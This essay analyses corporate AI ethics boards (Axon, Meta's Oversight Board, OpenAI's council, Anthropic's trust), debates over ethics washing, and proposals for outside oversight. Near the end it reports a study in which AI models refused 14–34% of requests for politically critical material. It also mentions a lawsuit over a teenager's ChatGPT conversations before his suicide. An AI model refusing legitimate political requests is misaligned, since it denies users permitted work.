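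Axon's board met the first condition because it told the company how civil liberties lawyers and city residents were likely to see a product, something Axon's engineers might easily have misjudged. It was fairly hard to replace, since few people know both policing and machine learning, although Axon did find new advisers. But it was hardly central. Axon didn't need its approval to sell anything, and the company went on selling Tasers and cameras after nine members left.

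Yet this board changed a decision about face recognition in 2019. If it had no power at all, the test wrongly classes it as symbolic. If the smallest degree of centrality is enough, the board passes, but so will many weak boards. The test seems more useful for comparing boards than for sorting them into two kinds. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade consider a similar objection, about an ethics office that only puts up posters, which happen to make some researchers think again. They accept that this could do some good, and reply that a company with a powerless office isn't necessarily ethics washing. That is fair, but it means they still call an office symbolic even though it changed what researchers did.

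It is also strange to require centrality of a body whose job includes stopping things. If an airport dismissed its security staff, passengers would board faster, and the disruption would come only when the regulator closed the airport. Similarly, a company that closes its ethics office will usually ship products sooner unless somebody penalizes it for the closure. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade suggest this might be customers and campaigners, governments, or people the company can't easily do without, such as major investors and scarce engineers. An ethics office therefore gets most of its power from others, and can lose it when their attention shifts, even if its mandate stays the same.

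### Meta's Oversight Board

According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Facebook, now called Meta, faced fury in 2018 over its failures to deal with hate speech in Myanmar and over the data firm Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained millions of people's details without consent. Facebook responded by creating the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who rule on disputed posts, which started work in 2020. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs and then chose the other early members with them.

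Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. According to the Board, the company announced $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million, which it can't take back under the trust's terms. The Board had 20 members in July 2026. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta has to reply to each recommendation.

This distinction mattered in a 2023 case from Cambodia. The Board reviewed a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his accounts.

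The Board has still produced more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, according to two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. This is the Board's own count, and Meta may have left out the most important parts of the recommendations it only partly adopted. But some of the changes are real. Meta's Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that the company now gives users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a government complains that the posts broke local law. Within a year, the share of users it notified had risen by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Someone whose post is removed at a government's request can at least learn why, and that benefit has to be counted under Bietti's first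 argument.

#### Does the Board divert attention?

Bietti expected the Board to shield Facebook from courts and legislatures, as well as to draw attention away from the news feed.

Events have mostly contradicted her on the first point. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their recommendation systems. Just Security mentions a recent judgment that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer law through insufficient safety practices for children. Neither the European legislators nor the New Mexico court treated the Board as a reason to leave Meta alone. Congress has passed nothing like the European law, but the First Amendment and ordinary political deadlock explain that well enough without the Board.

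Her second point has held up better. When the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The members clearly had the algorithm in mind, and they recommended that Facebook investigate its own part in the tensions that led to the attack on the Capitol, but they couldn't make the company tell them how the feed worked. Later that year they complained that Facebook had also not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, which they had learned more about from the *Wall Street Journal*.

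So the diversion came less from the members' narrow interests than from the company's control of information. The Oversight Board has since tried to widen its work. In *What We're Working on Next*, its plans for 2026, it promises to examine the use of AI to "detect, rank and enforce at scale". That includes ranking, which Bietti said the Board would leave alone, though a promise to study ranking does not give the Board the power to change it.

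#### January 2025 and after

In January 2025 Meta cut its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on discussing immigration and gender identity. According to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying whether it had examined their effects on human rights. Meta later asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, to other countries. Turner describes the task as advising on which factors to weigh. The Board could help Meta decide how to extend the replacement for fact-checkers, but Meta had already decided on its own to replace them in the United States.

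Meta's Oversight Board partly meets the test for power. It copes with uncertainty by taking responsibility for speech disputes in which any answer will anger somebody. Meta can't easily replace it, because the same rulings wouldn't look independent if the company wrote them itself. But the Board is less central than it may once have seemed. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in spring 2026 that Meta had reduced the Board's funding significantly, was referring fewer cases to it, and had told members that funding might stop after 2028. This suggests that Meta doesn't expect the end of the Board to disrupt its main work much.

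At the end of May 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028 and would keep referring cases to it. Reuters put the new funding at $13 million, less than half the annual amount Meta had promised in 2024.

The Board therefore has power in the everyday sense, since it can make Meta restore a post that Meta wants to remove, but Meta could close the Board without much trouble. Meta can't take back the money already in the trust, though it could decline to contribute more. The Board's power may have faded with the public anger of 2018 that produced it, and budget pressure from Meta's spending on AI may also be part of the explanation.

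### Power that still serves ethics washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade describe three kinds of ethics office that have power but can still contribute to ethics washing.

An *under-resourced* office acts on its values where it can, but is too small for the organisation. Meta's Oversight Board may be an example. It has made two hundred decisions since late 2020, about three a month, for platforms with billions of users. Its defenders can reply that a supreme court also hears few cases and matters because lower courts follow its rulings. That reply depends on Meta's moderators and automated systems applying each ruling to similar posts, which is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

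A *selectively committed* company follows its ethics office except when doing so is inconvenient. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade imagine managers who, worried about a deadline, release a product without review, sincerely believing it is safe. Meta's overhaul in January 2025 looks much like this, since the company followed the Board on individual posts and then rewrote the rules governing those posts without its usual procedure. Axon did consult its board about the drone, but then announced a larger version of what the board had rejected.

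The third kind is *co-opted*, meaning that wrongdoers use the office to help them. It might protect research subjects' right to consent, for example, while covering up misconduct elsewhere in the company. Nothing this serious has come to light about the boards discussed here. A milder form of capture, in which a board comes to share its company's outlook, is more plausible and harder to establish. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that the Board's first six decisions after the January overhaul showed it becoming, like Meta, more permissive about harmful or discriminatory speech.

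Six decisions are not many, and a board that applies international human rights law may have its own reasons for leaving offensive posts up. The Board also criticised the overhaul at the same time. A captured board would probably have been milder in September 2026, when the Board's long-term funding was still in doubt and its criticism of Meta became the headline of Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026).

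### Councils and trusts at AI companies

OpenAI formed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, two months after the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Its eight members were mostly researchers and doctors who study mental health or young people's use of technology, and their job was to advise on healthy use of AI. OpenAI said openly that it remained responsible for its decisions, which means the council can't bind it.

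In January 2026, the council's members unanimously warned OpenAI against a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The company at first meant to go ahead, but in March the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors also raised concerns. The council's warning may have been decisive, or it may have been one of several objections that OpenAI took more seriously once investors agreed. The public knows of the warning only because somebody told a newspaper, so this case has the same bias as the other leaked disputes.

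The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors, who oversee the chief executive. The Trust doesn't review products. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's filing to go public, the trustees may not directly own the company's stock, and the Trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. A share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything apart from the board majority.

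The Trust has more power on paper than any other body discussed here. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta about a post, but it can't replace the people who run Meta. Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that, as of July 2026, it operates in near-total opacity, with an unpublished governing agreement, one-year terms for trustees, and shareholder powers to override it that few people understand. The short terms may matter less than they seem to, because the trustees elect their own successors. A trustee who annoys the company therefore needs the support of fellow trustees, not managers, to stay on.

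The secrecy is a more serious problem. The trustees publish no reasoned opinions about Anthropic's conduct, and there is no public example of them making the company do something its managers opposed. They may never have needed to, if managers and trustees mostly agree or if managers anticipate what the trustees would accept. Outsiders have little besides the Trust's formal powers by which to judge whether it does any good.

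#### The Oversight Board's advice to AI companies

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the companies building AI. Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026) ("Meta's Oversight Board says in an open letter to AI companies") summarises the letter's conditions: an oversight body needs a diverse membership, can't work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

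Each of these conditions is harder to apply than it sounds. Google defended its council as a way to bring in diverse perspectives, but the most divisive of those perspectives led to the council's end. On independence, Just Security points out that Meta is still the only contributor to the Board's trust. It judges that this hasn't compromised the Board so far, but considers it a vulnerability and suggests a public interest fund supported by the whole industry. That resembles the common fund for bioethics that De Vries and Bosk wanted.

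Yoshino and Lemos had given a fuller list of demands in July. They want funding the company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal of members only for cause, published reasons, and a public response from the company to every decision and recommendation. They also want a standard the company can't rewrite when convenient, such as international human rights law. This last demand addresses what happened in January 2025, when Meta changed the rules its Board had been interpreting.

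The Board has an interest in whether AI companies accept independent oversight. In the negotiations Platformer described, one option was for the Board to break with Meta and for its trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. The Board's letter urging AI companies to accept such oversight therefore partly advertises a service the trust might supply. The letter's advice may still be right, but the people best placed to give it have spent years inside one arrangement and may underrate arrangements that would not need them.

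### Choosing a design

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask how a board could be designed to reduce the risks from AI. They identify five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions are binding, and its resources. They don't recommend one design for every company.

A board may interpret the company's principles, oversee the release of new models, or take reports from whistleblowers. If it only interprets principles, it will be consulted too late to influence most decisions, but reviewing every release takes far more of its members' time. Google's council was meant to cover a broad subject in four meetings a year.

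A company can set up an ethics board as an internal committee or as an outside body, either by contract or through a separate legal entity such as a trust. Insiders hear about a product sooner, but outsiders are harder to dismiss. Meta's trust for its Oversight Board shows that a separate legal structure protects the money a board already has but can't guarantee more.

Decisions about a board's membership include who selects the members, who can remove them and how many there are. Companies tend to pick the first members, even of boards they mean to be independent. If those members choose their successors, the company's influence should weaken with each round of appointments, unless the members choose people like themselves.

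Giving an ethics board binding power may not reduce risk more than asking it for advice, because a company that has to obey a board will take more care over what it lets the board decide. Suppose 8 of Larkfield's 20 products would treat applicants unfairly, and a board would recognise any of the 8 it reviewed. An advisory board that reviews all 20 prevents 2 unfair products if managers follow its advice a quarter of the time. A board that makes binding decisions on only 5 products also prevents 2 if those 5 include a proportionate share of the unfair ones. But if managers choose the 5, they will probably choose those they worry about least, and the board may prevent none. A binding board's greater power is therefore worth little unless the board or someone neutral picks its cases.

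A board's resources include information as well as money. Facebook's Oversight Board had a large budget and expert staff, but it got no answer when it asked about the news feed.

### Power and the freedom to ask

A board that can stop harmful products largely answers Bietti's complaint that corporate ethics work does little good, but it may still not be free to follow its moral reasoning to any conclusion.

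| Body | What it can make the company do | What it can consider |
|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Nothing | Hard questions under Google's own principles |
| Axon's first board | Nothing directly, but it could publish and resign | Axon's products and how police would use them |
| Oversight Board, on a post | Remove or restore the post | Whether Meta was right about that post |
| Oversight Board, on policy | Give a public reply | Meta's rules, so far as Meta supplies the facts |
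| OpenAI's council | Nothing | Users' well-being |
| Anthropic's Trust | Accept its choice of most directors | Potentially the whole company, in private |

Companies seem most willing to accept binding decisions on small matters. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a ruling against the way its news feed works could cost it billions. Companies also have a defensible reason to limit these boards. A company that gave eight part-time experts a veto over its whole business would in effect have appointed a second board of directors, with no duty to the employees or investors who would be hurt by its mistakes. Anthropic's Trust is the closest to an exception, and its trustees act by electing directors who do have such duties.

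However, a company can limit what a board may decide without limiting what it may ask, and the freedom to ask is what matters for Bietti's second argument. A board could have the final word only on single posts and still be free to publish its conclusions about the news feed, the advertising business or its own mandate. Its narrow rulings would then take little away from the worth of its members' inquiry, much as a judge who has to apply a bad statute can still explain in the judgment what is wrong with it. Axon's first board had something like this freedom without any binding power, and its 2019 report reads as better moral inquiry than a binding verdict on camera error rates would have been.

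Giving an ethics board power over a company may make its inquiry worse. Members who can force the company to act might soften a ruling for fear that the company will close the board, while members it ignores have less to lose by being frank. But people whose conclusions never affect anything can become careless about them, and a company has little reason to show its internal research to a board it plans to ignore.

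The Oversight Board has also tested language models, many of them made by companies that have never agreed to answer to it. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that when the Board asked for politically critical material, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the project as an attempt to extend the group's influence beyond Meta. No company chose the question or could stop the Board from publishing its findings, but none has to respond. The Board was also limited to studying what the models did when prompted, since it had no right to ask the companies how they had trained them.

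## Whether corporate misuse counts against ethics itself

Companies have deleted pledges, closed ethics teams and overruled their boards so often that some critics now think people should respond to technology's harms with law or political struggle instead of ethics. Bietti accepts much of their evidence but thinks many of them end up dismissing ethics as such, which is known as ethics bashing.

### The case for law and politics

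Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, argued for law in a 2018 article on AI and constitutional democracy. As Bietti quotes him, he asked which of AI's challenges society could "safely and with good conscience" leave to ethics, and which needed enforceable rules made by a democratic process. Law has the obvious advantage of enforcement, but the democratic process matters too. Voters can remove legislators, but nobody elected the people who wrote Google's principles, and that would be true even if Google kept every promise in them. The human rights expert Philip Alston was blunter the same year, joking at a conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

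Luke Munn's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) mostly attacks published principles. Munn calls them meaningless, because people disagree about what words like "fairness" require; isolated, because engineers study and work in places that largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nobody suffers for breaking them. He thinks the money and effort spent writing them would do more good elsewhere, for instance in auditing particular systems.

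Some people who are not hostile to the field also worry about wasted effort. Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that funding agencies and universities reward researchers for presenting their work as AI ethics, which can draw attention away from poverty or climate change. This incentive can also make researchers misdescribe a problem. For example, someone who studies the ethics of self-driving cars may never ask whether a country with many traffic deaths should build more railways. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it hardly counts against ethics, because which problem most deserves the money is an ethical question.

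Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote for the same special issue as Bietti, and both emphasise politics. Green borrows Harold Lasswell's description of politics as "who gets what, when, how". By this standard, data scientists are political actors whether or not they want to be. He compares them to the traffic engineers whom American cities hired in the 1920s to fix the chaos caused by cars. The engineers believed that efficient traffic benefited everybody, so they timed the signals to keep cars moving, which helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. A professional code requiring honesty and care would probably not have made them ask whom the streets were for.

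Green also describes how scientists can use ethics to keep the public out. In the 1970s, calls for public participation in genetic engineering alarmed biologists, who held a conference at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and treated the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could competently discuss. Green sees the same pattern in the European expert group that removed "red lines" from its AI guidelines.

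Hu compares tech ethics with human rights. In 1974, poorer countries proposed a New International Economic Order, under which rich and poor states would have had equal votes on global economic questions. The project failed, and a more modest ideal of human rights, which did not challenge the distribution of wealth, took its place. Powerful governments found this ideal easy to adopt. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration's human rights official defended the record of El Salvador's military government, which was responsible for tens of thousands of civilian deaths.

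Hu thinks technology companies use ethics in a similar way. Google's chief executive presented expansion into China as something close to a moral duty, because people there were finding fake cancer treatments online. But Hu doesn't believe that companies were bound to take over the language of ethics, or that they have done so permanently. A company that talks about ethics concedes that the public may judge it by moral standards, and Google's employees have held Google to its ethical claims more than once.

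### What Bietti's reply establishes

Bietti answers that the critics confuse what companies call ethics in their brochures with the activity of working out what is right. A company can misuse the word without discrediting the activity, just as a fraudulent charity doesn't discredit generosity. She adds that anyone who calls a corporate practice wrong is already making a moral argument.

Tafani's *What's wrong with “AI ethics” narratives* (2022) illustrates Bietti's point well. Tafani calls corporate AI ethics a distortion of ethics and a way to avoid regulation. She wants the law to ban automated statistical decisions about people's lives because such systems label people as things and treat them accordingly, which amounts to denying that people have rights. This is a moral argument, and a rather Kantian one. Tafani would not object to that description, since she thinks an authentic moral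 discussion of AI has to be political.

The reply is correct, but it proves less than Bietti needs. People can make moral claims without doing moral philosophy, just as they can count their change without studying number theory. A critic who says Larkfield cheats job applicants could admit that this is a moral claim and still doubt that philosophers have anything to add.

Philosophy has more to add when people who condemn the same industry want different things. Munn favours audits of AI systems, while Tafani wants to forbid a whole class of decisions. An audit might be enough if Larkfield's rankings are wrong because they are inaccurate. But if it is wrong to sort people this way at all, even an accurate ranking would be wrong, and an audit would only help Larkfield sell it. A legislator has to choose between these views before she can draft a law, and she can't make that choice by studying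 who has power over whom.

Bietti's charge also fits some of her targets poorly. She cites Green among those who draw an artificial line between ethics and political action. But in his introduction to the special issue, Green writes that moral philosophy is essential to improving technology, and warns critics not to surrender the word "ethics" to companies. He distinguishes moral reasoning from what companies do in its name, much as Bietti does. They differ mostly on tactics. Green worries that praising ethics will lend respectability to corporate programmes, while Bietti worries that people who dismiss ethics will forget how much they rely on it.

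### Dworkin and the line between law and morality

Bietti has a more theoretical reply to Nemitz. She thinks he separates law from ethics as legal positivists do. They hold that what the law *is* depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted, not on whether it is just. She cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in response, who argued that judges often can't say what the law is without making a moral judgement.

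Dworkin's favourite example was a New York case from 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, who had named him in his will and seemed likely to change it. The statute on wills did not say that murderers couldn't inherit, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges needed this moral principle to discover what the law already required. Similarly, if a statute prohibited "unfair" ranking of job applicants, a court would have to decide what fairness demands. On this view, law cannot replace ethics, because lawyers need moral argument to find out what the law means.

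Positivists can answer that the New York judges made new law for good moral reasons, and that positivists never denied that judges and legislators have such reasons. But Nemitz's argument doesn't depend on positivism, so it survives even if Dworkin was right. He was concerned with who makes the rules and what happens to those who break them. A follower of Dworkin can agree that a court can usually do far more to Larkfield for breaking a statute than for breaking a pledge on its website.

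So Dworkin gives Bietti good grounds for saying that law needs moral reasoning, but not for saying that moral reasoning can do without law. She doesn't claim the latter, and thinks morality requires effective laws and strong outside checks on AI systems, especially where they affect vulnerable people. She and Nemitz might well support the same legislation. Her best point against him is perhaps that he can't use a statute to answer his own question about what society can leave to ethics in good conscience.

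### Companies can misuse law too

If misuse by companies discredited ethics, it would discredit law too. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, writing in the same special issue, describes how companies use obedience to the law to make themselves respectable. In 2017, former employees accused Uber of tolerating sexual harassment. The board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate, and adopted his recommendations. The chief executive left, and Uber began to present itself as a law-abiding company. But the investigation covered the culture at headquarters, not the low pay and harsh contracts that drivers had complained about. Viljoen argues that by dealing seriously with unlawful conduct, Uber made the rest of its business, which was lawful, look legitimate.

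Companies help to write the law too. In Virginia, Amazon increased its political donations tenfold over four years before legislators passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington state, its lobbyists got wording into a 2017 biometric data law which ensured that the law would barely affect Amazon's services.

Viljoen also rejects the idea that technology companies do harm because they operate where there is no law. Property and contract law already shape how they make money, and Uber could treat its drivers as independent contractors because the law allowed it. She concludes that society needs more democratic institutions, including more democratic ways of making law, and that until it has them, appeals to ethics or lawfulness will disappoint people.

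This helps Bietti. Most people who hear about the Virginia bill conclude that someone other than Amazon should draft the next one, not that law is useless, and it seems fair to treat ethics the same way. However, ethics is more exposed to misuse, because Larkfield's job applicants can't vote out the managers who wrote its principles the way Virginians can vote out legislators who passed a bad law. On the other hand, a law that a company has captured can do more damage than a captured code of ethics, since it binds everybody and may delay a better law for years.

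### Whether principles invite misuse

Bietti's reply does not explain why ethics has been so easy to misuse. Van Maanen (2022) offers one explanation in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*. He agrees that it is dangerous to confuse a company's use of ethics with ethics itself, but he suspects that philosophers have made this misuse easier by concentrating on principles and theories. His example is a 2019 paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who compared six sets of AI principles, found a lot of overlap, and merged them into one framework, adding a principle. A company can adopt such a list without learning anything about the people its products affect.

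Van Maanen's alternative draws partly on casuistry, an old method of settling moral questions by comparing a doubtful case with clearer ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to revive it in the 1980s, after working on an American national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds and beliefs, but they usually agreed on what to do about a particular kind of experiment. They began to disagree when they explained their reasons in terms of principles.

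Van Maanen takes some questions to ask before judging anything from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who is doing what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He adds his own question about whom to act with. He also wants ethicists to collect stories of people who have changed something, such as María Salguero, who maps the killings of women in Mexico. He would call all this "politics" instead of "ethics", because he thinks "politics" would be harder for publicity departments to use and more inviting to people who have never read Kant.

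Suppose a reviewer at Larkfield has only the company's principles to work from, which require its products to be fair. She checks the error rates and reports that the products are fair. If she started from van Maanen's questions, she might learn that employers buy the software to avoid reading applications, that rejected applicants never hear why, and that the tester's certificate stops anyone from complaining. She might also realise that a trade union could do more about these problems than she can. Larkfield would have some trouble using a report with these findings in its advertising.

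This is an improvement on a list of principles, but it doesn't show that ethics was the wrong tool. After the reviewer has answered all the questions, she still has to decide whether the arrangement is unjust. Van Maanen thinks the reviewer's judgement should make sense in terms of the norms of the practice she is judging, but in the business of hiring software those norms may be largely Larkfield's. Bietti agrees that abstract principles rarely guide anyone, and praises Helen Nissenbaum's work on what privacy requires in particular settings, so she and Van Maanen seem to disagree more about what to call this kind of inquiry than about how to do it.

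His explanation of the misuse is also doubtful, though he presents it as only one factor and leaves funding and lobbying mostly aside. Casuistry got its bad name because critics such as Blaise Pascal thought casuists could excuse almost anything by attending to the details of each case. A method that flexible would suit a rich client. Bioethicists have reasoned from cases for decades, and drug companies have still hired many of them. The commission on which Jonsen and Toulmin worked later published its own short list of principles, the Belmont Report of 1979. Those principles became influential in American research, where review boards can block a study. This suggests that the power to enforce a standard matters more than whether it takes the form of a principle or a precedent. Google's old ban on weapons showed that precision matters too.

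Björn Lundgren defended guidelines against Munn in *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023), and there are good arguments on his side. People's disagreement about fairness doesn't make the word meaningless, any more than disputes about "reasonable" care make negligence law meaningless. Guidelines can also be useful without influencing most engineers, because staff can quote them against the company, as they did at Google. This benefit is real but modest, and it doesn't answer Munn's complaint that the same effort might have achieved more elsewhere.

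### Us-washing

Critics of corporate ethics can also flatter themselves. Harcourt coined the term "us-washing" in 2026 for whitewashing ourselves by blaming AI. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community symbolically transfers its own badness to an animal to cleanse itself. In his view, whatever is bad about AI is our own badness, because the people who now build chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved belong to the same species that tried to reduce workers to machines with the production line. Consumers are implicated too, since they were listing their requirements for a romantic partner in newspaper advertisements long before dating apps.

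This is a useful warning for anyone who says that "the algorithm" turned down a job applicant. Larkfield's managers decided to sell the software, and an employer chose to let it reject 900 people in one morning. If critics talk only about the software or the company that made it, they give the employer less blame than it deserves.

But "us" includes both the employer, who shares the blame, and the applicant, who does not, because she had no say in what would read her application. A company accused of wrongdoing might welcome the claim that everyone is responsible, since when millions of people share the blame, very little is expected of any of them. Harcourt's warning is most useful as a reason to find out who built the product, who bought it and who profited, which is more or less van Maanen's first question.

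### Moving ethics out of companies

Bietti would move most of this work outside companies. She wants philosophers and ethics boards to have mandates that extend beyond any company, and she says that companies must not be their only or main source of funding. She also thinks policy changes should mostly begin outside companies.

Her first argument, that a company's control keeps ethics work from doing much good, supports this where the company's interests conflict with the public's. It supports it less where those interests align, because insiders can correct a product before it harms anyone. Her second argument is that ethical inquiry needs the freedom to follow a question anywhere, and whether people work inside or outside a company is only a rough guide to whether they have that freedom. The European expert group, for example, worked outside any company and still could not write "red lines".

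Her third argument may even count against the remedy. If the appearance of ethics lulls the public, approval from an independent body should lull it more than approval from a company's own staff. Outside bodies therefore need to be at least as careful as companies to say what they left out.

Outsiders also have ties to companies that don't involve money. Hu points out that research groups look effective when companies adopt their proposals, which tempts them to ask what companies will accept instead of what justice requires. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, was encouraged when Apple and Google added features that help people limit their phone use. The features are convenient, but they were about the least either company could have done. Harris would have had the same reason to welcome them if his centre had never received industry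 money.

Bietti's condition on funding is also too simple. Imagine one research centre that gets 40% of its budget from a single technology company, and another that gets 60% from ten companies, each paying 6%. Only the first meets her condition. But if it offended its sponsor, it would have to dismiss many of its staff, while the second could offend any one of its sponsors and carry on. If the second offended all ten, say by recommending a ban on something they all sell, it would be worse off than the first. Company money is also hard to replace, and the alternatives have their own problems. Hu notes that public funding has shrunk and that rich donors have filled the gap. The financier Stephen Schwarzman, for example, gave $350 million towards a college of computing at MIT that bears his name.

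The greatest loss from moving ethics out of companies would be knowledge. Van Maanen gives three reasons not to judge a practice from a distance: critics understand it less well, their judgements may mean little to the people in it, and those people are less likely to act on them. Yet he also thinks that current AI ethics is too close to the industry. These views are compatible, because seeing what a company does up close is different from depending on its goodwill.

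American nuclear regulation separates the two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every power plant and moves them after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The industry pays for most of this through fees, but the law requires them, so a plant that dislikes an inspector's report can't stop paying. Something similar might work for Larkfield. A law could make companies that sell hiring software pay into a fund, which a public body would use to employ reviewers. The reviewers would have the right to inspect unreleased products, read applicants' complaints and publish what they found. This would not strictly meet Bietti's condition, since nearly all the money would come from companies. But no company could choose the reviewers, dismiss them or tell them which questions to avoid, which is what her condition was meant to prevent.

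Even then, reviewers would see only what the law entitled them to see. An engineer might mention a doubt to a colleague over lunch but not to an inspector, for fear of starting an investigation. For that reason alone, leaving companies without any ethicists of their own would probably be a mistake.
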